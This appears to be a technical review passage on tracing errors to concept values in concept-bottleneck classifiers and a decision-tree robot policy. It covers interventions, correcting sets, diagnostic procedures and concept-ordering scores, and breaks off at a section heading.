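# Tracing failures to concepts in concept-bottleneck models and robot policies

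## How concept-based policies decide, and where they can go wrong

A concept-based policy is a control program that picks a robot's actions in two stages. It first estimates a list of facts about the scene, called concepts, that a person could check by looking, such as "the microwave door is open" or "the bread is inside the microwave". It then chooses an action using only those estimates. The design comes from image classification, where researchers wanted users such as radiologists to see which signs of disease a program had found in an x-ray before accepting its diagnosis.

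Suppose a robot arm has just put bread into a microwave and should now close the door, but its policy chooses "open the microwave". *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case like this, in which the policy's estimate for "bread inside microwave" was too low, and raising that one number by hand changed the choice to "close". Saying that the bread estimate caused the mistake could mean that the choice depended on the estimate, that the estimate was wrong, or that a correct estimate would have let the robot complete the task. Good evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

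### The two stages

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its standard form. A concept predictor g turns an input x, such as an image, into a vector ĉ = g(x) with one number for each of k concepts. A decision rule f turns those numbers into the output, f(g(x)). The input can influence the output only through ĉ, and this restriction is the "bottleneck" in "concept-bottleneck model" (CBM). Koh and colleagues built one model that graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 clinical signs and another that distinguished 200 bird species by 112 attributes such as wing colour.

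A concept-based policy has the same structure as a concept-bottleneck model, but it outputs an action. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) writes the policy as π(s) = f(g(s)), where s is the state of the environment, g maps the state to concept values, and f maps those values to an action or to the probabilities of the possible actions. Concept values usually lie between 0 and 1, though some concepts are quantities such as an object's position.

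The restriction also makes it reasonable to look for the cause of a failure among the concepts. If the model chose wrongly, the fault lies in ĉ, f, or the list of concepts that ĉ covers. Some designs add a side channel that carries image information past the concepts, which helps when the list is incomplete. But Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may also carry information about a concept, which would prevent anyone from cleanly changing that concept alone to see its effect.

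### Training, and changing a value by hand

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. Here c stands for the true concept labels, y for the right answer, L_C for the error on concepts and L_Y for the error on the answer.

- Independent training fits g to predict c from x, and separately fits f to predict y from the true c. The two parts meet only when the model runs.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's own output, minimising L_Y(f(ĉ), y).
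- Joint training fits both at once, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ goes to 0 the model becomes an ordinary classifier that ignores the concept labels, and a very large λ amounts to sequential training.

Policies that learn from reward complicate this, because the states they visit change as they improve. Earlier methods trained on a joint loss, the reward-based loss plus a weighted concept loss, which required a concept label for every state the agent met, often millions of them. Ye and colleagues instead train g and f in alternation. They collect states with the current policy, obtain labels for a small selection, train g on those, freeze g, train f by reinforcement learning, and repeat with the improved policy. Wen and colleagues use a method between joint and separate training for their robot. They train the concept predictor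 together with a simple linear classifier of actions, discard the classifier, and then fit the final decision rule to the predicted concept values.

An intervention replaces a concept value by hand and recomputes the decision, and a correction is an intervention that puts in the true value. Both change only the model, so setting "bread inside microwave" to 1 does not put bread in the microwave. The concept also does not have to cause the right answer in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, correcting the value for swelling in a knee with arthritis can improve the model's grade, although swelling does not cause arthritis.

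The effect of correcting a concept value depends on how the model was trained. An independently trained f was trained only on true concepts, so a correction gives it the kind of input it was fitted to. A sequentially trained f has adapted to g's typical errors and may handle true values less well. With joint training and a small λ, the values can drift away from the concepts they are named after. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model this way, with λ = 0.01, substituting the true values slightly raised its error. Values show leakage when they carry information beyond their concept, and leakage is one of the main reasons to distrust a simple explanation based on a single concept.

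### Three kinds of decision rule

The most common decision rule is linear. For each possible answer, the model multiplies every concept value by that answer's weight for the concept, adds the results into a score, and picks the answer with the highest score. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, a 2025 paper, still describes the second stage as typically a sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero. In *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021) treat the list of concept values and their weights as the full explanation of a linear decision. This list shows how much each concept added to a score, but many concepts usually add something, so a wrong score may not come from any single wrong term.

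A decision tree instead applies a series of tests. Each test compares one concept value with a threshold τ fixed in training, and the input goes left if the value is at most τ and right otherwise, until it reaches an action. The tests that one input passes through form its decision path. Changing a concept that the path doesn't test can't change the decision, so there are few concepts to check when the decision is wrong. Wen and colleagues fitted both a decision tree and a linear rule to the same concept values for the bread-heating task. The tree's decision paths had 3.8 tests on average, while the linear rule gave nonzero weights to an average of 19 concept values per action, counting values from the present and previous steps.

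The third option is a small neural network. Koh and colleagues used one with three layers for the x-rays, and Ye and colleagues use networks for their policies. A concept has no fixed weight in such a network, because its influence depends on the values of the other concepts. Finding out which concepts mattered requires varying their values and watching the output, or estimating their influence with another method applied after training.

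### From a chosen skill to a moving arm

The high-level policy in Wen and colleagues' robot uses concepts to pick a skill from a fixed list, such as "close the microwave" or "move the bread to the plate", rather than to choose motor commands. A separately trained low-level controller then carries out the skill. Heating bread takes seven steps, which use five different skills. The controllers can succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, but a controller that succeeded 90 per cent of the time, independently at each step, would complete all seven steps in fewer than half of the attempts. The robot can therefore fail at the task even when its high-level policy chooses every skill correctly.

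### Four places for a failure

Bad execution of a correctly chosen skill is the easiest failure to tell apart from the others, provided the chosen skill was recorded. The concepts did not cause this kind of failure. A wrong choice has three possible causes.

The concept predictor may have misidentified what was in the scene. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully controlled test using pictures of cartoon robots, whose body parts determine which of two types they belong to. The knee detector did no better than chance, even though knees helped determine a robot's type.

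A faulty decision rule can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct description. It may rely on a concept that happened to coincide with the right answer in training, or give a relevant concept no weight. Skirzyński and colleagues produced the second fault on purpose by forcing the weight on the knees concept to zero. The model became more accurate before any correction, because the zero weight kept a useless detector's errors from affecting its decisions. But when they corrected every concept, it gained only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the model with the weight left free.

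A model can also fail because its list of concepts leaves out a fact it needs, and correcting the listed concepts cannot supply that fact. In the same experiment, some robots had foot shapes that never appeared in training, and the concept list had no entry for these shapes. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77 per cent of these robots correctly and 92 per cent of the others. With a complete list, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent.

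The bread-heating task shows the same gap in a robot. Its 11 concepts describe the door, the bread, the plate and where objects are, but none records whether the robot has already switched the microwave on. Both before and after the robot does so, the concepts describe a closed door with bread inside, but the right skill is "set the switch" the first time and "open the microwave" the second. A rule that used only the current concepts, even with their true values, would have to get one of the two wrong. When Wen and colleagues also gave the tree the previous step's concept values, which differ between the two moments, it got through 85 per cent of the sequence on average before its first wrong choice, up from 36 per cent.

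### The test with true concepts

Suppose the right action is a*, but the policy chose something else, so f(ĉ) ≠ a*. A simple first step in sorting these cases is to run the same rule on the true concept values, written c* in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024), and look at f(c*).

If f(c*) is still wrong, reading every listed concept correctly would not have prevented the error. According to Steinmann and colleagues, either the concepts are insufficient for the task or the rule has learned something like a spurious correlation. (The model may also have misread a concept, which this test does not rule out.) Searching for another situation with the same c* but a different right action can often distinguish insufficient concepts from a bad rule. If there is one, as with the microwave switch, no rule of this form could get both situations right,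 and the list needs another concept. If there is none, the rule is the more likely cause.

If f(c*) is right, at least one concept was misread, because the rule stayed the same and the decision changed when only the concept values did. "Misread" is meant a little loosely here. An estimate of 0.55 for a true fact is closer to true than false, but a tree with a threshold of 0.6 treats the fact as false. Whether to blame the estimate or the threshold is then partly a matter of taste.

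The idea predates its use on concepts. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a program that captioned photographs using three components in sequence. Paid workers repaired one component's output, the next component received the repaired version, and other people judged the new caption. The designers had expected improvements to the first component, which detects objects, to help most, but repairs to the last, which ranks candidate captions, helped more. Some repairs made the captions worse. In one case, workers removed a wrongly detected computer from the word list, and the next component, which treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely, described a person instead. Correcting concepts can likewise worsen the decisions of a rule that has adapted to uncorrected ones, so Steinmann and colleagues use only independently trained models.

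The test needs true concept labels and a known right action, and both take work to obtain outside a simulator. Ye and colleagues could read exact concept labels from the source code in three of their five environments. Wen and colleagues, who used a real arm and a camera, had a vision-language model (a large model that answers questions about images) label the training pictures. The model labeled the first of every 50 frames, and the other 49 were given the same labels. It was told to answer "false" when unsure. Such labels seem good enough for training, but if c* itself contains errors, the test can wrongly attribute a failure to the concept predictor or the rule. When diagnosing a particular failure, it is safer to have a person look at the picture.

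Even with perfect labels, the test replaces all the concept values at once, so it shows that wrong values caused the failure but not which ones. Suppose the rule closes the microwave only if the door is open and the bread is inside, and the predictor wrongly marks both conditions false. Correcting either value alone doesn't change the decision. The correcting set, the smallest group of corrections that makes the decision right, contains both, so a search that tries one concept at a time will miss it.

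### What it means to blame a concept

An attribution names a particular concept value as responsible for a particular failure. In practice the word covers three claims.

The weakest claim about a concept's role in a decision is that the decision was sensitive to it, meaning that some change to the concept's value alone would have changed the decision. Checking this doesn't require knowing the true state of the scene, so sensitivity is not evidence of an error. For example, a policy that correctly detects an open door may be highly sensitive to "door open".

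The second claim is that concept j was misread, meaning that the predicted value ĉ_j differs from the true value c*_j. Checking this requires the concept's true label but not the correct action. It does not show that the error affected the action, since the tree may never have tested that concept when choosing it.

The third is that correcting this value alone would have given the right action. This implies the other two, because the correction must have changed both the value and the decision. The other two do not imply it, as the example with two misread concepts shows. A correction that does not improve the outcome is weak evidence that a concept is unimportant. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper on teams of agents, found that correcting the agents' estimates of position and orientation left their win rate in simulation unchanged, probably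 because those estimates were already accurate.

When a policy acts over many steps, a correction "would have prevented the failure" only if the rest of the task also goes well, not just the action at that moment. *HPFA* (2026) gives a definition for language models that also applies here. It defines the root cause of a failed chain of reasoning as the earliest step that someone could replace to make the final answer correct, with every later step generated again. *DeFA* (2026) addresses a similar question about failed language-model agents but has a language model judge what would have happened, which takes less work but is weaker evidence. On a robot, the strict test means putting the scene back as it was, correcting the concept value and letting the arm finish the task. Wen and colleagues' evaluation instead records each wrong choice and runs the right skill anyway. This tests later choices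 fairly, but it doesn't show whether the wrong skill would have ruined the task or whether the policy would have recovered.

The evidence is uneven. Case reports on Wen and colleagues' robot give examples of single corrections. Most controlled experiments have used image classifiers, and fewer have tested policies that act over many steps. Monitoring studies of robots often concern policies with no concept layer. Theoretical work, some of it tested, covers the conditions under which blaming one concept goes wrong: leakage, concepts that tend to occur together, and values close to a threshold.

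## Case reports from a robot whose skills are chosen by a decision tree

Wen and colleagues gave their robot four tasks, and for each task they trace one wrong choice to a single concept value. How much to trust these diagnoses depends partly on where the concept values came from.

### Training the concept values and the tree

The robot is a Franka Emika Panda arm with a fixed camera beside it. In the nine-step Fruits-Snacks task, it puts fruit in a fridge and boxed snacks in a cabinet. Heat-Bread is the seven-step microwave task. In the nine-step Cola task, the robot pours cola into a cup of ice and puts the milk away, and in the 11-step Coffee task, it brews coffee by hand through a funnel. After each skill, a script returns the arm to the same pose so that it doesn't block the camera when the policy chooses the next skill.

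*SkillTree* (2024), an earlier method with the same first author, used a decision tree to choose among learned skills in long control tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, such trees usually need structured input, such as a short list of numbers, rather than a camera image. Estimating named concepts from the image provides that list.

A language model generated concepts for each task from a description of the task, the available skills and the expert's sequence of steps. The researchers then removed concepts that were ambiguous, duplicated, irrelevant or impossible to see from the side camera. This left 17 concepts for Fruits-Snacks, 11 for Heat-Bread, 14 for Cola and 21 for Coffee. Some still overlap, such as "bread inside microwave" and "object inside microwave".

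The training set is small. For each task, the researchers ran the expert sequence five times and kept the first 50 camera frames, about five seconds, after each skill started. The vision-language model labeled only one frame in 50, and the researchers copied that label to the others. For Heat-Bread, with five runs of seven steps, only 35 of the 1,750 training frames have labels of their own. If the door opened during those five seconds, the later frames were still labeled "closed". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that some copied labels may be wrong but found that copying worked well in practice. They don't report how often the finished concept values match the scene, so the accuracy of those values can be judged only indirectly, by how often the policy chooses the right skill.

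The concept predictor starts with ResNet-18, an existing image network that stays fixed throughout and turns each picture into a list h of 512 numbers. A trained layer then computes one weighted sum z_k of these numbers for each concept k and converts it into a concept value:

ĉ_k = σ(p_k·z_k + q_k), where z = Wh.

The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights W, as well as p_k and q_k, which stretch and shift the scale separately for each concept. Wen and colleagues call this last step calibration, but they don't check whether concepts with a value of 0.7 are true 70 per cent of the time. Training penalises values that differ from the labels. The temporary linear classifier adds a penalty for values that don't predict the right skill. This second penalty helps with the task but can cause leakage.

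With the concept values fixed, a standard algorithm grew the decision tree. At each point it picked the concept and threshold that best separated the skills in the training data, up to a limit of seven tests in a row. The version with history also receives the concept values from the previous step. To train it, the researchers paired each frame from one skill with each frame from the next, so 100 frames from a single transition give 2,500 examples. The first step has no previous values, so the tree receives the current values twice.

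### How Wen and colleagues scored the policy

The main measure is the completion rate, the share of an episode's steps that the policy gets right before its first mistake. For an episode of T steps, with chosen skills a_t and expert skills a*_t,

CR = (1/T) · max{m : a_t = a*_t for every t ≤ m}.

If the first mistake comes at the third of seven steps, the completion rate is 2/7, or 29 per cent, even if every later choice is right. A low completion rate can occur even when accuracy at each step is fairly good. A policy that chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, independently at each step, would average about 37 per cent on the 11 steps of Coffee.

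The researchers evaluated the policy on the physical robot, with changes in lighting, object positions and irrelevant objects, but the policy never really controlled the arm. They replaced every wrong choice with the expert's skill, so the arm performed the same sequence of skills in every episode, and scoring the policy on recorded episodes would have tested much the same thing. The main results may come from recordings. According to the paper, its comparisons of training settings used recorded images, and in one of them the averages and spreads for three tasks match the main results to the second decimal.

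Some of the choices scored as errors might have been harmless. In Fruits-Snacks, the expert puts the mango in the fridge before the lemon. Choosing the lemon first would count as an error, although either order gets both into the fridge.

### Results on the four tasks

The table gives the average completion rate, in per cent, and its standard deviation across five training runs. The sparse linear rule used the same concept values as the tree, so the comparison isolates the effect of the decision rule.

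| Task | Tree, no history | Linear rule, no history | Tree, with history | Linear rule, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits-Snacks | 95.56 ± 2.54 | 85.71 ± 0.00 | 94.92 ± 6.22 | 100.00 ± 0.00 |
| Heat-Bread | 35.71 ± 7.00 | 29.71 ± 1.40 | 84.57 ± 4.64 | 79.71 ± 3.88 |
| Cola | 78.44 ± 5.60 | 69.78 ± 2.47 | 95.11 ± 4.48 | 87.33 ± 2.18 |
| Coffee | 22.55 ± 14.48 | 14.55 ± 6.50 | 37.09 ± 17.36 | 18.18 ± 6.08 |

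With history, the tree did better than the linear rule on three tasks and worse on Fruits-Snacks, where the linear rule made no mistakes. Its lead of about five points on Heat-Bread is roughly the size of the spread between training runs. On Coffee its average was twice that of the linear rule, but the spread was 17 points, and the evaluation used only five episodes. The paper gives ten episodes for each of the other tasks. (The Fruits-Snacks averages don't fit that number. A rate of 94.92 per cent is 299 steps out of 315, which is what seven episodes of nine steps in each of five runs would give.)

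The other methods mostly did worse. A vision-language model that was given history and chose skills directly reached 68 per cent on Heat-Bread and 5 per cent on Coffee. Two earlier concept-bottleneck methods, given the same lists of concepts, scored below 64 per cent on every task.

History matters so much on Heat-Bread because some steps have the same current concept values. One such pair is the closed-door steps before and after heating. In another pair, the door is open with the bread inside, once just after the robot puts the bread in and again just before it takes it out. A rule given only the true current values of the 11 concepts could therefore get at most the first four steps right, for a completion rate of 57 per cent.

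### Short paths and many weights

In the other tasks, as in Heat-Bread, decision paths were short and the linear rule had many weights. On average, a decision passed through 3.2 tests in Fruits-Snacks, 4.1 in Cola and 5.8 in Coffee, while the linear rule had between 15 and 19 nonzero weights per skill.

These counts are not quite comparable because the path length describes one decision, while the number of weights describes the whole rule. A weight contributes almost nothing to a decision when its concept value is near zero, so a fairer comparison would count the concepts that noticeably changed the linear rule's score in each decision. Still, Wen and colleagues have some evidence that the linear rule needs many concepts. When they kept only its most important ones, it needed about 12 of the 14 concepts to recover its completion rate on Cola, nearly all 11 on Heat-Bread and 15 on Coffee,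 but only seven on Fruits-Snacks.

A path can also contain more tests than the explanation needs. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) looked for paths that test a feature unnecessarily, meaning that the other tests on the path already guarantee the same answer. In trees of at most six levels trained on public datasets, the share of such paths ranged from none in a few datasets to 86 per cent in one about cars. A robot's decision path can therefore include a misread concept that made no difference to the choice. Recomputing the decision with that concept corrected guards against blaming it for the failure.

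A tree can also be large even when its paths are short. The Coffee trees contained about 55 tests on average, and the Fruits-Snacks trees contained eight. This difference affects how reliably the paper's procedure finds the right concept.

### From a wrong choice to a suspect concept

Wen and colleagues use the structure of the tree to decide which concept to change. A leaf is an end point of the tree, where it gives a skill, and several leaves can give the same skill. The procedure has five steps:

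1. Take the path that led to the wrong skill.
2. Find every leaf that gives the right skill, and the path to each.
3. Among these paths, pick the one that shares the most tests with the wrong path, counting from the top of the tree.
4. Find the last test that the two paths share. They take different branches there, so the concept in this test is the suspect.
5. Move the suspect's value to the side of the threshold that matches the scene, leave everything else alone, and run the tree again.

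The first four steps amount to walking back up the tree from the wrong leaf to the first test whose other branch contains the right skill. If several paths to the right skill share the same number of tests with the wrong path, they all branch off from it at the same test, so the suspect is the same. In the version with history, that test also shows whether the suspect value belongs to the current step or the previous one.

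The search for a suspect uses only the tree, the wrong leaf and the name of the right skill, not the picture or the true concept values. Two mistakes that end in the same leaf and have the same right skill will therefore have the same suspect, even if the concept predictor misread different concepts in the two scenes.

In the Heat-Bread case, the suspect concept was "bread inside microwave", which had a value of 0.555 against a threshold of 0.578. When Wen and colleagues set the value to 1.0, the decision tree chose the right skill, "close the microwave". The original value was only 0.023 below the threshold, so this is one of the borderline cases where the threshold could also be at fault.

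The Fruits-Snacks case looks more like a plain misreading. The policy chose to open the cabinet when it should have moved a box of crackers into it. The cabinet was already open, but the value of "cabinet door open" was 0.20, below the threshold of 0.29. Changing this value led the tree to the right skill. A value of 0.4 would count as true for the cabinet door but false for the bread, because the algorithm puts each threshold wherever it best separates the training examples, even if that is far from 0.5.

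The remaining cases apply the same steps to one mistake in Cola and one in Coffee.

In the bread and cabinet door cases, the robot had misread the suspected concept, and changing only that concept's value made the decision tree choose the right skill. This supports the strongest of the three claims about blame, at least for a single choice of skill.

### A small tree that gives the wrong suspect

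The procedure can also name a concept that the model read correctly. Consider an invented tree with three concepts, x, y and z, and two skills, A and B:

- If x is at most 0.5, the tree tests y. It chooses A if y is at most 0.4 and B otherwise.
- If x is above 0.5, the tree tests z. It chooses A if z is at most 0.6 and B otherwise.

Suppose x and z are true in the actual scene and y is false. With these values, the tree goes right at x and right at z, and chooses B, the correct skill. But the model predicts x = 0.3, y = 0.2 and z = 0.9, so the tree goes left at x and left at y, and chooses A.

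Two paths lead to B. Both tests on the first path are also on the wrong path, and the two split only at y. The second path splits from the wrong one at x, the first test. The procedure picks the path that shares more tests with the wrong one, so it identifies y as the misread concept. But y is false in the scene and the model correctly gave it a low value, so the misread concept is x.

Raising y above 0.4 would produce B, so someone who only checked whether the edit fixed the choice would call the diagnosis successful. But the edit would make the model's description of the scene worse, because x would still be wrong and y would now be wrong too. If the researchers then retrained the model to recognise y better, they would be working on a concept that was correct in this case.

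A person can find the mistake by checking the values against the scene. The check rules out y, which is false, as the model estimated. It also shows that x is true, although the model put it below the threshold. Setting x to 1 sends the tree to the test on z, and since z is 0.9, the tree chooses B. The last step of the procedure implicitly requires this check, because it moves the value to the side of the threshold that matches the scene. But in the invented case, y is already on that side, and the procedure doesn't include a next step for this situation.

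A small change would fix this. A person can start at the top of the tree, compare each test on the wrong path with the scene, and stop at the first disagreement. This works if the tree gives the right skill on the true concept values. The path for the true values must then split from the wrong path at some test, where the concept was on the wrong side of its threshold and the other branch contains the right skill. The procedure picks the lowest test whose other branch contains the right skill, so the misread concept is either the suspect or one tested higher up. Paths have about four tests, so the check takes very little work.

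The procedure can only go wrong in this way if the right skill appears at more than one leaf. A tree with eight tests has nine leaves, and Fruits-Snacks has nine skills, so if every skill has a leaf, each has exactly one. Then the only path to the right skill is the one that the true values follow (assuming again that the tree is right on the true values), and the suspected concept is always one that was misread. The cabinet-door diagnosis is therefore fairly secure even without looking at the picture. In Coffee, about 56 leaves share eight skills, an average of seven leaves per skill, so there are many more opportunities for the procedure to pick a nearby leaf and blame a concept that was read correctly.

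### When changing one value is not enough

Correcting a misread concept doesn't guarantee that the tree will select the right skill. The correction sends the input down the other branch, where the outcome depends on new tests of other concepts.

In the invented tree, suppose the model had also predicted 0.3 for z instead of the correct 0.9. Correcting x alone would lead to the test on z, where the low value would make the tree choose A again, so both x and z need correction. The original path never tested z, so a search restricted to concepts on that path would miss it. Raising y alone would still give B, which would make the false diagnosis look even better than correcting x alone.

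*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) explains a model's decisions with a small decision tree. In its loan example, the tree denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 because the applicant is at most 25, is a clerk and earns at most 900. Four paths lead to approval. Either an income above 900 or a different job would be enough. The other two paths require an age above 25 and either a different job or an income above 1,500, so the tree would still deny the loan if only the age changed.

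If the robot misread several concepts, one can correct the first value that disagrees with the scene, run the tree again from the top, and continue checking along the new path until the tree chooses the right skill. Each correction makes the input follow the path of the true values further down the tree, so this procedure always reaches the right skill if the tree chooses that skill for the true values. It may make more corrections than necessary because it doesn't search for the smallest set that would work.

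### Choosing among several possible repairs

The loan example also shows that more than one change can work on its own. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2019), a survey of methods for finding changes that would alter a model's output, describes the general problem that several such changes often exist and it isn't clear which to select.

A common answer is to prefer the smallest change, but this doesn't help in the invented tree as first described, where the required rise is just over 0.2 for either x or y. Distance in the tree is no better guide. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) built a system that explains a decision tree's credit scores through conversation. They note that reaching a distant leaf may also require changing only one feature, so their system counts the features that have to change instead of measuring how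 close two leaves are. By that count x and y would tie in the invented tree, which is at least better than preferring y.

Izza and colleagues show how to list every minimal set of features whose change could alter a tree's answer, in time that grows only modestly with the size of the tree. The method compares the input with each path to a different answer and records the set of features that conflict with that path. It then drops any set that contains a smaller one. If restricted to paths that give the right skill, it would return x and y as separate candidates in the original version of the invented tree.

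When a robot misreads a scene, there is a fact about which candidate concepts it misread, and at most some of them were. No such fact settles whether a loan applicant should seek a higher income or a different job. Listing all the robot's candidate concepts and checking each against the picture would use this information, and the result wouldn't depend on which leaf of the decision tree is nearest.

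### What four examples can establish

The four cases show that this kind of diagnosis is possible on a physical robot's camera images. In each of the two cases with published numbers, the researchers identified one wrong value, stated what the scene contained, and showed that editing the value changed the robot's choice of skill. A heat map over an image usually provides less information than this, and the diagnosis required no retraining.

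These case reports cannot show how often the diagnosis is right. Wen and colleagues don't say how they chose the cases or whether the procedure failed on others. The paper diagnoses only one mistake from the Coffee task, although there were many more. If each of the five trained trees ran all five Coffee episodes, an average completion rate of 37 per cent means that at least 16 of those 25 runs contained a mistake.

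This is a common gap in research on explaining models. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, found that 33 per cent of the papers it covered evaluated their explanations only with anecdotal evidence. Some papers without a quantitative test argued that their model was interpretable by design. The same could be argued of a decision tree, because anyone can read its path, but reading the path correctly doesn't show which of its concept values was wrong, as the invented tree shows. *Position* (2026), a paper about models of genetic sequences, argues that showing one to five successful examples gives no information about the typical quality of explanations. It recommends that researchers report results over all test cases and state how they picked any examples they show.

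Such a count would take little work for Wen and colleagues' robot. Someone would label the concepts on the path of every recorded mistake, then report how often the suspected concept was misread and how often correcting it alone gave the right skill. Mistakes that remain even when every concept has its true value would need a separate count, because correcting concepts could not fix them. Coffee would be the most informative task, because it has the most mistakes and the largest trees.

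## Experiments on image classifiers that correct concepts to find the source of errors

When an image dataset has a true label for every concept, researchers can correct the concepts behind thousands of wrong decisions and count how often the decision becomes right. Koh and colleagues began this work with knee x-rays and bird photographs. Later researchers have mostly studied which concept a person should check first and how to find groups of errors with the same cause.

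### Equal accuracy, unequal response to correction

The x-ray dataset contains 36,369 images with grades on a four-level scale. Koh and colleagues replaced the model's concept values with radiologists' readings, one after another in a fixed order, and recomputed the grade each time. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

A model's accuracy before correction did not predict how much correction improved it. The independently trained model started with a slightly larger error than the sequentially trained one (0.435 against 0.418) but had the smaller error after all ten corrections. Replacing the three-layer decision rule with a linear one left initial accuracy about the same but made corrections less helpful, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

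Independent and sequential models can predict the same wrong concept values for an x-ray, yet correcting those values may fix one model's grade and not the other's. This is another reason why a concept may still have caused an error even if correcting it doesn't help.

For the 11,788 bird photographs, Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together. Someone who looks at a wing can name its colour, which determines "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing-colour concept. Corrections improved accuracy substantially, but a large gain required correcting several groups, partly because the researchers picked the groups at random. In the examples they show, correcting a single group was enough to give the right species.

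Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels. If more than half of the crows in the dataset had black wings, they labelled every crow as black-winged. If the model correctly identified the wings of an unusual crow as brown, the "correction" would replace a right value with a wrong one. It might still fix the decision, because the new value is more typical of crows. A successful correction on this dataset therefore shows that the model's value differed from the norm for the species, which usually but not always means that the model misread the picture. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic, even though they corrected only concepts visible in the photograph.

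### One error can have several correcting sets

For a set S of concepts, let c̃_S be the list with the true values for the concepts in S and the model's values for the rest. A correcting set is a smallest S for which f(c̃_S) equals the right answer y*.

In an invented example, a rule outputs "waterbird" if at least two of three concepts are present: webbed feet, a flat bill and a long neck. A photograph shows a bird with all three.

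- If the model detects only the webbed feet, correcting either the bill or the neck is enough. There are two correcting sets, with one concept each.
- If the model detects none of the three, no single correction works but any two do. There are three correcting sets, and no concept belongs to all of them.

In the first case, blaming the missed bill is no more correct than blaming the missed neck, so reporting only one of them would make the attribution look more definite than it is. (The example also assumes that correcting one concept leaves the others alone, which some newer models deliberately change, and that further corrections never undo a repair, which fails for some rules.)

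If the rule receives values of 0 or 1, only misread concepts can matter, so finding every correcting set doesn't require testing all 6,216 pairs and 227,920 triples of the 112 concepts. Koh and colleagues' independent model misread about 3.4 per cent of the bird concepts, or roughly four per photograph, and four concepts have only 15 combinations. Wrong decisions probably involve more misreadings than average, but even ten would give only 1,023 combinations. The search takes little computation once the true labels exist. Getting the labels takes more work, so most research has concentrated on which concept to ask a person about.

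### Choosing which concept to check first

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of choosing which concepts to correct first. One starts with the concepts whose predicted values are closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. On the bird photographs, this order halved the error in identifying species after 12 corrections, while a random order took 43 corrections.

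Ordering concepts by their actual error, |ĉ_j − c*_j|, worked exceptionally well on every dataset. Shin and colleagues point out that this order is unavailable when a model is in use, because nobody knows the true concept values. But it can be used to attribute past failures in a labelled dataset, where those values are known.

Another of their scores, the Expected Change in Target Prediction (ECTP), asks how much a person's answer about a concept would change the decision on average:

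T_j = (1 − ĉ_j)·KL(ŷ with ĉ_j = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_j·KL(ŷ with ĉ_j = 1 ‖ ŷ)

ŷ is the model's original list of class probabilities, and the score treats ĉ_j as the probability that the concept is present. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i·ln(p_i/q_i), measures how far one list of probabilities, p, is from another, q. It is zero when they are the same and is measured in nats.

Suppose a model gives the right one of two species a probability of 0.2, and its value for "webbed feet" is 0.45. Setting the concept to 0 would lower the probability to 0.1, and setting it to 1 would raise it to 0.8. The two divergences are

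0.1·ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9·ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.037 and 0.8·ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.832,

so T = 0.55·0.037 + 0.45·0.832 ≈ 0.39 nats. On a dataset of skin diseases, ECTP gave the best order among the scores that don't need true values, although its lead over random order was smaller than the gains on the bird photographs.

The score gives very little weight to confident mistakes. If setting a concept predicted to be absent to 1 shifts the decision by 1 nat, the second term is 0.45 when ĉ = 0.45 but only 0.02 when ĉ = 0.02. The first term doesn't make up the difference, because moving a value from 0.02 to 0 changes the decision very little. Setting a concept to 1 can shift the decision more when ĉ starts near zero, but the shift would have to be over 20 times as large to compensate.

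This weighting is sensible before anyone knows whether the decision is wrong. If the values are well calibrated, a concept with a value of 0.02 is present only 2 per cent of the time, so asking about it usually wastes a question. But knowing that the decision was wrong changes the probability that the concept is present. Suppose that, for inputs with this value, the model always errs when the concept is present and errs 5 per cent of the time when it is absent. The concept is then present in 29 per cent of the wrong decisions (0.02/(0.02 + 0.98·0.05)). A score meant for attribution should therefore weight the shift by about 0.29, but ECTP weights it by 0.02.

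In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) ranked concepts by how much each added to a linear rule's score. They took news articles and restaurant reviews that a model had got wrong, had three doctoral students label the true concepts, and corrected concepts in ranked order until the decision became right. This ranking did worse than random order, possibly because a missed concept with a value near zero adds almost nothing to the score and is therefore ranked last. Shin and colleagues tested a similar score on groups of bird concepts, and it also failed to beat random order.

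Shen and colleagues' own method fits a sum of small decision trees that imitates the model's decision rule, then ranks groups of up to three concepts that appear together in the trees. Correcting concepts in this order fixed errors in fewer rounds and left fewer errors that no recommended correction could fix. In one case, the model gave a restaurant review five stars instead of four because it put too much weight on "customer expectations", which the review did not contain. Correcting that concept together with overall satisfaction and service quality produced the right rating in one round.

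The number of rounds approximates the size of correcting sets, but one round can change three concepts, and another order might have needed fewer. The trees also imitate the original rule imperfectly, choosing the right species in the bird photographs 75.9 per cent of the time, against 79.8 per cent for the original model, so they sometimes explain a decision that the original rule didn't make.

### Grouping errors that share a misreading

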